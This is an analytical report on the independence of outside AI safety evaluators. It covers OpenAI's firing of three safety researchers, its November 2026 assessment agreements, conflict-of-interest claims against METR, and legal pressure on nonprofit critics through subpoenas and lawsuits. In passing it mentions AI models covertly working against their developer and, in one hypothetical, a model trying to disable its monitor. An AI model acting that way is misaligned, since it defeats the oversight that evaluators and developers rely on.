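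The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to third-party safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to her account, reported by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves open whether it objected to something she did with it.

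OpenAI's public explanation is less specific. In a statement on October 9, it said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that raising safety concerns played any part in the firings. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that their conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private.

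OpenAI had a legitimate reason to look for a leak. Rivals could profit from knowing how it designs its models, and even Anthropic, which has given METR much broader access, tells its employees not to share model architectures with METR. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak. But Korbak says using them is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and an innocent employee who used them would have no record to clear himself with.

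Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. The timing fits, since all three researchers were pushing for commitments on monitoring when OpenAI fired them. However, OpenAI had tolerated a lot of criticism until then. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi quotes a recent post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

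OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it believes the three researchers mishandled, and the researchers have publicly produced no direct evidence of retaliation. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). OpenAI could reveal a lot without giving away secrets, for example by naming the rule it believes each researcher broke and saying whether any information left the company.

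OpenAI did not accuse METR of wrongdoing in its October statement or in its reported comments to the press. Unnamed people told the Journal that the dismissed staff had allegedly shared confidential information with a third-party safety organization, but an organization can receive such information without breaching any duty. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. If Greenblatt had leaked material he obtained as METR's contractor, METR would have had to answer for it, but nobody has publicly shown that he did. METR has since hired him. It declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals and told the Journal that it takes confidentiality seriously.

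### Damage without a complaint

An evaluator depends on employees who are willing to point out problems. After the dismissals, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties, CNBC reported. Wang feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on," according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These accounts are secondhand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, though frightened employees are unlikely to speak publicly about their fear.

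OpenAI's denial can do little to reassure its employees because, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had retaliated against its staff would have strong incentives to deny it. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong also don't know how to avoid doing the same thing.

Even a modest amount of fear can deprive an evaluator of a lot of information. As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten engineers know about a flaw in a monitoring system, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 97%. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the flaw falls to 40%. The evaluator would have no way of knowing what it had missed, and could in good faith publish a more favorable report than the developer deserved.

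Evaluators also risk losing access, which a developer can cut without accusing them of anything. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. About six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. The agreement is narrower than METR had wanted, but the dismissals may not be the reason. Balesni says that in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

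In the earlier inequality, D (the value of the burden itself to the filer) can be large here even though there is no filing. No official receives the allegation, so none can screen it out if it is weak. A large D does not make OpenAI's decision strategic. The company lost three researchers and attracted questions from Congress, and it is unlikely to have chosen those consequences just to inconvenience METR.

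Clear rules on what employees may tell evaluators, and through which channels, would help both sides. An employee who followed them would have a defense, and OpenAI could more easily prove violations by others. The researchers asked for such rules in an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. The rules would have to cover personal phones and messaging apps, since OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal.

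### The November agreements

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table summarizes the arrangements as Zvi and ITPro described them.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on agreeing its scope |
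| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

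OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. It agrees on the scope of each engagement in advance and supplies the access it considers necessary. According to Mother Jones, it can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyze internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive."

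OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. This partly meets the researchers' request for clear rules, because employees know what is allowed, but it also prevents an engineer from warning Apollo privately through the approved process. In the earlier example, if OpenAI approved only three of the ten engineers, the evaluator would have a 66% chance of hearing about the flaw if none of the three was afraid, and a 14% chance if all three were.

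Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report what it found. Without access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, so OpenAI could not block the claim in secret. The rule also keeps office rumors out of what Apollo publishes. But asking for the attestation could expose the engineer, especially if only a few people knew about the gap.

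Apollo's redaction terms are fairly strong compared with earlier arrangements. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. For example, if Apollo's only proof that a model tried to disable its monitor were a log containing trade secrets, OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the log. Apollo could still report the finding and tell readers that they could not check the evidence.

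The terms leave room for disagreement because a passage can be both confidential and embarrassing. OpenAI will notice confidential information more readily in a damaging passage than in a flattering one. Apollo can describe the effect of a redaction, which makes abuse easier to detect, but readers would still have to rely on Apollo's judgment about evidence they cannot see. An outside referee with access to the unredacted report would solve part of this problem.

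METR and Redwood had weaker terms for their test of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of the summary therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a password or the most alarming result. Both organizations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

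Other developers commonly control confidential material too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating developer, and the developer then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Before the November agreements, OpenAI had often published outside findings itself. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it reported on assessors' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant." Letting assessors write their own reports, even with redactions, improves on that practice.

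Critics mostly compared the agreements with Sam Altman's September promise that evaluators would have "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back. Zvi objected that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious omission because an assessor could find every tested safeguard sound without learning whether OpenAI uses it consistently.

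OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims under review. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the projects a reasonable first step.

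Outside evaluators get much less access than employees do, so OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. But METR can learn a lot from one very large training run if it can choose its own experiments, and it would learn little from reading Slack without access to the models. The planned follow-on work will be a better indication of OpenAI's intentions than the first contracts.

### Ties to effective altruism

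Other critics distrust the evaluators themselves. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), and critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a catastrophic risk.

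Conservative publications have made this charge most forcefully. Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) argued that shared friends, donors and beliefs could make METR reluctant to challenge Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei and later served on the trust that helps govern Anthropic. METR denies Townhall's characterization.

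The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* says that people linked to effective altruism used the Hugging Face incident to build support for slowing AI development, and it describes METR's 91-page report as laying groundwork for that effort. This is nearly the opposite of Townhall's accusation, because on this theory METR would exaggerate danger, whereas Townhall suspects it of overlooking danger at Anthropic. Both could be true if METR were harsh toward OpenAI and lenient toward Anthropic. A critic could test that by comparing how METR treated similar evidence from the two companies.

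The Stanford Review documents many personal and financial connections, but these do not show that anyone changed a finding. To discredit the Hugging Face report, a critic would need to point to a claim that is inconsistent with the logs. The report's methods are a better reason for caution, regardless of its authors' ties to effective altruism. The authors said they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with significantly worse judgment than human researchers, and Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

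A shared belief that AI is dangerous is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense. Financial auditors presumably all disapprove of fraud, and that doesn't disqualify them. The belief could still bias which tests an evaluator chooses or how it interprets ambiguous evidence. The best protection is to publish enough for someone who disagrees to repeat the work. Money and family ties are different because they can give an evaluator something to gain from a particular result. AB 1405's independence rule likewise focuses on interests and relationships.

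Substack writer Kevin Bass makes the most specific financial allegation. He claims that Anthropic shares donated by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim but did not verify it. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. At that size, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost the foundation $77 million, more than METR's $71 million in recent commitments. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That removes a personal motive, but the foundation would still have less to give away if the shares lost value.

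Bass's allegation would be a valid conflict-of-interest complaint if METR depended on money from a funder with a large stake in Anthropic. He would not have to prove that the funder had asked for a favorable result, because a dependent evaluator might hold back criticism without being asked. METR's policy of refusing money from AI companies does not fully answer the charge, since a shareholder can have the same interest as the company.

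One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Axios that he joined after the investigation had ended. If so, he was not on the board during the investigation, but it would also help to know when he and OpenAI began discussing the role. The report was very damaging to OpenAI, which makes favoritism toward the company less likely. The marriage would be a much clearer conflict if the same investigator worked on one of METR's new assessments of OpenAI.

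| Alleged tie | What would make it a real conflict | What METR could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A funder holds Anthropic shares | METR depends on that funder's money | Each major funder's share of the budget and known stakes in AI developers |
| An investigator's spouse sits on the OpenAI foundation's board | He held the seat or was discussing it during the investigation, or the investigator assesses OpenAI now | When the discussions and the appointment took place, and any work from which METR has excluded the investigator |
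| A former Anthropic employee now works at METR | The person still owns Anthropic shares or assesses their own past work | Remaining shares, former duties and excluded assignments |
| Staff share beliefs about AI risk | Those beliefs led them to ignore contrary evidence | Methods, data and any dissenting views within the team |

Attaching these details to each report would be more useful than METR's general policy and list of funders, because readers want to know about the people who did that assessment. If an evaluator still owns a large stake in the company under review, disclosure is not enough, and METR should assign someone else.

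AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, but a shortage of unconnected experts also makes it more important to disclose connections. Using different firms would not remove the problem. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but a future offer could be worth far more to Goodfire's owners than any assessment fee.

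## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits during its court fight with Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, left in 2018 and now runs a rival, xAI. METR's critics can only ask who funds it, but a company in a lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand that kind of information, even from a group that is not a party to the suit.

### How the demand works

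Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a lawyer for either side in a federal lawsuit demand relevant documents from outsiders. The lawyer signs the subpoena and a process server delivers it. No judge reads it first, so an excessive demand starts costing the recipient money before any official considers whether it is justified.

The recipient first has to preserve its records. It should stop routine deletion and turn off disappearing messages, because a court can punish it for destroying subpoenaed documents. It also needs a lawyer quickly, since it has 14 days to object in writing, or less if the subpoena sets an earlier deadline. A timely objection suspends the duty to hand over the disputed documents. The two sides then usually negotiate details such as whose emails to search and for which months.

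If the two sides cannot agree, the one that wants the documents has to ask a judge to order the other to produce them. The recipient can also ask the judge to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena, but objecting and waiting is cheaper. Ignoring a subpoena risks contempt of court, and avoiding the process server may not work. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI in person before a magistrate judge allowed service by FedEx, according to Eslinger's *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (2025).

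### The recipients and the requests

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims alleging that Musk was running a campaign against the company (OpenAI, 2025), and in August the judge ruled that Musk had to face the counterclaims (Malay Mail, 2025). They gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to look for any groups that Musk was secretly funding or directing.

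NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* names six more: Encode, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI a year later over the Hugging Face breach. These seven were mainly watchdog and advocacy groups. The Future of Life Institute came closest to being an evaluator because it surveys developers about their safety practices, but it does not test models confidentially as METR and Apollo do.

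Encode had three full-time employees. It had campaigned for SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, and had filed an amicus brief (an outsider's submission to the court) supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August 2025, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served an OpenAI subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode received one too. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Encode refused to produce any documents, saying Musk did not fund it, and that Calvin said OpenAI had not responded.

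Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests to Encode, and Zvi's *OpenAI #15* transcribes them.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | Connection to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 and 8 | Musk's role in founding Encode, any money from him, and his involvement in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
| 2 and 3 | Coordination or communications about OpenAI or the lawsuit with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg | Direct for Musk, weaker for the others |
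| 9 | The February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI, and any other bid | Direct for Musk's own offer |
| 5 | Documents sufficient to show every funder, with amounts and dates | Only if Musk's money came through someone else |
| 6 | All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure, and possible changes to it | None required |
| 7 | All documents about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI, including any involvement by Musk | Only for part of the request |

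Request 7 covered Calvin's private messages about the bill with California legislators and former OpenAI employees, whether or not the messages mentioned Musk. The bill included whistleblower protections, so some of those messages could have identified people who had criticized OpenAI in confidence.

The subpoena to the Midas Project was similar but did not mention SB 53. It asked for the group's funding sources and for all documents about OpenAI's governance or potential for-profit investment in the company. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public it had spoken to about the restructuring. His reading is fair, since an email from a former employee about OpenAI's restructuring is a document about its governance.

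### OpenAI's explanation

Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties with a competing commercial interest. He found it suspicious that a safety group had sided with Musk. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told reporters that the aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether those funders held stakes in competitors.

This explanation fits six of the nine requests to Encode reasonably well. It also partly supports Request 5. A group could truthfully deny receiving money from Musk without knowing he had given it through an intermediary, and a full list of funders would let OpenAI check. But OpenAI could have asked for a sworn statement first, or for the names of large donors only, which would have exposed fewer people with no connection to Musk.

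Kwon also said that the Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time of Musk's lawsuits. Johnston replied in October 2025 that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. That means it started around March 2024, weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, so Kwon was right about the timing. But the timing is weak evidence of a connection to Musk, because OpenAI's governance had been a major public controversy since its board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

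The most detailed criticism came from Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned alongside several of the recipients. He accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to narrow, well-founded requests about Musk. But he pointed out that Encode's brief already disclosed who had funded it, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs in the case. The groups had all publicly opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and Page said they had all publicly criticized Musk too. Their criticism of Musk makes a secret alliance with him less likely, though a group can criticize a donor.

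OpenAI's theory cannot justify Request 6 or most of Request 7, because OpenAI has its own governance records and a nonprofit's opinions about them are irrelevant to whether Musk harassed the company. Kwon answered that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. Lawyers do often work this way, but adding the word "all" takes the sender no effort, while a three-person group has to hire counsel to find out which requests the other side is serious about.

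The excessive requests do not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist, said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great." Kwon defended the subpoenas rather than blaming the lawyers, so OpenAI at least stood by the requests once it knew about the objections.

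The burden of the subpoenas could have benefited OpenAI, whatever its intent. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, and he kept quiet about the details until Newsom had signed SB 53 because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. Johnston received his subpoena in the weeks before the attorneys general of California and Delaware decided whether to approve the restructuring. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told NBC News that the foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general.

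### What the court decided

Encode's dispute seems to have ended without a ruling. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the lawyers' exchanges were civil, that discovery had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. If OpenAI had badly needed the documents, it would probably have asked a judge to order their production. It may have decided that they were not worth the effort, or expected to lose.

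The court did rule on an overlapping subject, OpenAI's requests for documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any role Meta had played in it. Meta, also not a party to the case, argued that OpenAI should get such documents from the bidders instead (Rogelberg, 2025). OpenAI's lawyers called their requests targeted and said they covered "weeks, not years." On August 29, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had blocked further discovery on the offer and said it must wait. Encode could have cited that ruling against Request 9 and the parts of Requests 2 and 3 that concerned Meta. Calvin says a magistrate judge also chastised OpenAI over its conduct in discovery more broadly.

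Narrow requests were more successful. In October 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI cofounder, to give Musk's side a "self-deleting" memo by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). Musk's lawyers wanted one identifiable document that the judge considered relevant, whereas Request 6 to Encode would have covered years of emails.

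OpenAI won its trial against Musk in spring 2026, so it evidently did not need Encode's files to defend itself. The files might have mattered more to its counterclaims.

### The Midas Project's insurance

Johnston said that after news reports about the subpoena, insurers refused to cover the Midas Project. According to The Verge, he said at least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He suggested that making an organization uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation.

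Johnston's account is plausible, because insurers commonly ask applicants about legal disputes and may consider a small group in conflict with a very rich company a bad risk. But the published reports rely on Johnston, and no insurer has publicly confirmed his account. He could easily help confirm it by publishing a refusal letter with the insurer's name removed, and a broker could say whether the group would have qualified before the subpoena.

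If he is right, winning the dispute over the documents would not have repaired the damage. An insurer worried about future lawsuits has little reason to care that a judge narrowed an earlier subpoena. An uninsured group would have to pay for its own defense or find a legal defense fund, and it might avoid criticizing wealthy companies until it had one. This could happen even if OpenAI neither intended it nor knew about it.

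### Protections and their price

A subpoena can cost its recipient much more than its sender, as this invented example shows. Suppose lawyers on both sides charge $600 an hour. The sender's lawyer spends five hours adapting an existing subpoena, which costs $3,000. The recipient's lawyer spends 15 hours on a written objection ($9,000) or 60 hours on a motion to quash ($36,000). If the recipient complies, reviewing 30,000 documents costs $60,000, assuming junior reviewers charge $100 an hour and read 50 documents an hour. Discovery can cost far more than this when the target is a defendant, as Media Matters was when X Corp. sued it.

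The cheapest defense is usually to object that the request is irrelevant or disproportionate. Federal rules limit discovery to matters relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, considering the stakes, the parties' resources and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A recipient can raise this in its objection letter, which costs $9,000 in the example. If the sender gives up, as OpenAI apparently did with Encode, the recipient spends nothing more. A court fight costs more, even when it is quick. In a separate lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI, X Corp. and xAI moved to compel discovery on January 5, 2026, and by the end of the month the dispute had required a status report, a written objection from OpenAI and a hearing, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026).

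A protective order limits who can read the documents and what they can use them for. It can restrict the most sensitive material to the other side's outside lawyers. The parties often already have such an order, so extending it to a subpoena recipient may take only a few hours of negotiation. But the recipient still has to collect and review the documents, so the order saves little or none of the $60,000.

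Courts can also make the sender of a subpoena pay some of the recipient's costs. When a judge orders an outsider to the lawsuit to comply over its objection, Rule 45 requires the judge to protect it from significant expense. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California held that $20,000 was significant for a nonprofit advocacy group and that the party demanding the documents had to pay enough of the cost to make the rest insignificant. The recipient has to object first and document its expenses. The rule does not help a group that refuses to comply and never hears back, because no judge has ordered it to comply. Encode could have sought sanctions for an undue burden, but it would have had to spend more on lawyers, and judges rarely grant such sanctions without signs of bad faith or carelessness.

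The First Amendment also gives associations a privilege against disclosure. Under *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), from the same appeals court, a group must first show that disclosure would probably discourage people from joining, supporting or speaking freely within it. The other side must then show that the information is highly relevant, that its request is carefully tailored and that it cannot get the information in a less intrusive way. The privilege is stronger against a demand for the names of all of a group's donors or its private strategy messages about a bill than against a request for records of payments from Musk, which is narrow and directly relevant. To claim the privilege, a group usually needs sworn statements from staff or supporters, which add to its legal bill and may require frightened people to identify themselves.

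### Evaluators with confidential data

An evaluator would find it harder to argue that its records are irrelevant. Encode had no inside knowledge of Musk's dealings with OpenAI, but the notes of METR's investigators are plainly relevant to a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. METR could still use Meta's argument and tell the other side to get OpenAI's logs from OpenAI, but that would not work for the investigators' own drafts and interview notes, which only they hold.

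A confidentiality agreement does not override a subpoena. It may require the evaluator to notify the developer, which can then ask the court, at its own expense, to protect its secrets. This works well when the developer wants to keep the material private, but not when the developer is the one demanding it. For example, OpenAI has no reason to protect an engineer who criticized it to METR, and it might want the engineer's name in a lawsuit. Evaluators that test competing developers face a similar problem, because a company suing a rival could demand the evaluator's records of the rival's unreleased models.

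Rule 45 has two provisions that fit evaluators better than the First Amendment privilege does. A judge may quash a subpoena that demands trade secrets or other confidential research. A judge may also quash one that demands an expert's opinions if neither side hired the expert or requested the study that produced them, and if the opinions do not describe the specific events in dispute. The second provision might protect METR's general measurements of time horizons, but probably not its findings about the Hugging Face breach. The sender can overcome either provision by showing a substantial need that it cannot otherwise meet without undue hardship and by ensuring that the subpoenaed person is reasonably compensated.

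Researchers have won such disputes. In 1998 a federal appeals court in Boston refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of Netscape, a competitor. The court reasoned that forced disclosure would make people less willing to talk to researchers. An evaluator that depends on frank conversations with a developer's staff could make the same argument, although judges elsewhere do not have to follow the 1998 decision.

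Litigants in other lawsuits can also obtain documents produced in the first. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give testimony from the Musk case, including Altman's, to its opponents in separate copyright suits, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). An evaluator that gives sensitive records to one litigant should therefore insist on being told if anyone else requests them.

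Evaluators can reduce the risk before a subpoena arrives by keeping interviewees' names out of their notes and deleting raw material on a fixed schedule. They cannot start deleting once they have received a subpoena. AB 1405's 10-year record-keeping rule will give registered auditors in California less freedom even before then.

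## X Corp.'s lawsuits against CCDH and Media Matters

In 2023 X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, sued two nonprofits, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and Media Matters for America, over their research on hateful content there. As defendants, they could have to pay damages as well as hand over documents, whereas OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project only demanded documents. A federal judge in California dismissed the case against CCDH less than eight months after X filed it. In the Texas case against Media Matters, the two sides were still exchanging documents in the summer of 2026.

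### The complaint against CCDH

CCDH publishes free reports on hate speech and misinformation. X objected to three of its publications, including "Toxic Twitter", a February 2023 report about accounts that Elon Musk reinstated after buying the company. CCDH collected 9,615 public tweets from ten of these accounts and estimated that the ten would earn Twitter up to $19 million a year from advertising.

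X sued CCDH over how it got its data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), X alleged that CCDH had used an automated tool to collect tweets ("scraping"), which the terms of service prohibited without Twitter's consent. X also alleged that the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, had shared with CCDH its login for Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media posts under a license from X.

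X said it had lost "at least tens of millions of dollars" because the research scared off advertisers. At least eight companies had paused their spending, and at least five more had paused plans for future campaigns. X accused CCDH of choosing unrepresentative posts and presenting them misleadingly, but it did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove that CCDH had published something false.

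### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) responded in November 2023 with an anti-SLAPP motion, a request that a court dismiss a strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) early (*Defendants CCDH US and CCDH UK's Motion to Dismiss and Anti-SLAPP Motion*, 2023).

1. The defendant files the motion, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. This pauses discovery unless the judge finds good cause to allow some.
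2. The defendant shows that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue.
3. The plaintiff then has to show a probability of winning. Despite the name, this only requires a legally sound claim with enough evidence to support a verdict if a jury believed it.
4. If the plaintiff can't do this, the judge strikes the claim and orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees for the motion. A defendant who files a frivolous motion pays the plaintiff's fees instead.
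5. If the judge denies the motion, the defendant can usually appeal immediately, which pauses the case.

In the earlier inequality, early dismissal lowers D (what the burden is worth to the filer) and the fee award raises qS (the expected sanction). The fee award is also easier on honest plaintiffs than a penalty for everyone who loses, because someone with an uncertain but reasonable claim can survive the motion, lose at trial and owe nothing under the anti-SLAPP statute.

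X opposed CCDH's motion at the second step by arguing that its case was about data security, not speech. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed, reasoning that collecting data for a report is newsgathering, which the statute also protects, and that X's claimed losses all came from what CCDH had published. X's lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had alleged no losses that would have occurred if CCDH had scraped the tweets and thrown them away.

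CCDH did not have to prove at this step that it had obtained the data lawfully. Courts consider that question at the third step, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the statute just by accusing a researcher of breaking a contract.

### Why the judge dismissed the case

Breyer ruled for CCDH on March 25, 2024. He struck X's three claims under California law and dismissed the federal claim separately, because state anti-SLAPP laws do not apply to federal claims.

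| Claim | What CCDH had allegedly done | Why Breyer rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Scraped tweets in violation of Twitter's terms | The lost revenue came from CCDH's speech, and CCDH could not have foreseen it when it accepted the terms |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law | Used a borrowed login to reach Brandwatch's data | X alleged no technological harm, such as corrupted files |
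| Interference with X's contract with Brandwatch, and inducing its breach | Used the same login | Any failure by Brandwatch to secure the data came before CCDH's access, and X again sought damages for speech |

The contract claim matters most to uninvited researchers, because they often accept a product's terms of service to test it. California limits damages for breach of contract to losses the parties could reasonably have foreseen when they made the agreement. CCDH joined Twitter in 2019, three years before Musk bought it. Breyer found it implausible that CCDH could have foreseen then that Twitter would reinstate banned accounts, CCDH would report on them and advertisers would leave.

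The First Amendment was another obstacle to X's claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on a 1999 appeals court decision about Food Lion, a supermarket chain that ABC had investigated undercover. Food Lion could not recover sales lost through viewers' reactions to the broadcast because it had not met the stricter requirements for defamation. A plaintiff can still recover losses that would have occurred even without publication, such as the cost of new security after an intrusion.

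X asked to amend its complaint to add costs of this kind. It said its engineers and security staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, investigating what CCDH had taken. Breyer did not believe the investigation was necessary, because CCDH had stated in its report which tool it used and how many tweets it collected. He refused the amendment partly because he suspected X wanted to make CCDH spend more on its defense. He concluded that X had sued to punish CCDH for its criticism.

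The order protects researchers less than this conclusion suggests. Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken the ban on scraping, or whether the ban was valid. He also dismissed CCDH's argument that a small nonprofit should not have to endure discovery against a rich opponent, calling it "emotional rather than legal." A researcher whose automated tests overloaded a company's servers might therefore have to pay for the damage, even if the company's real grievance was the research.

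A company can also write its terms to make damages easier to claim. Terms X introduced in November 2024 charge $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in a day beyond the permitted amount. CCDH's 9,615 tweets would have been far below that threshold, but an AI developer could set a much lower one.

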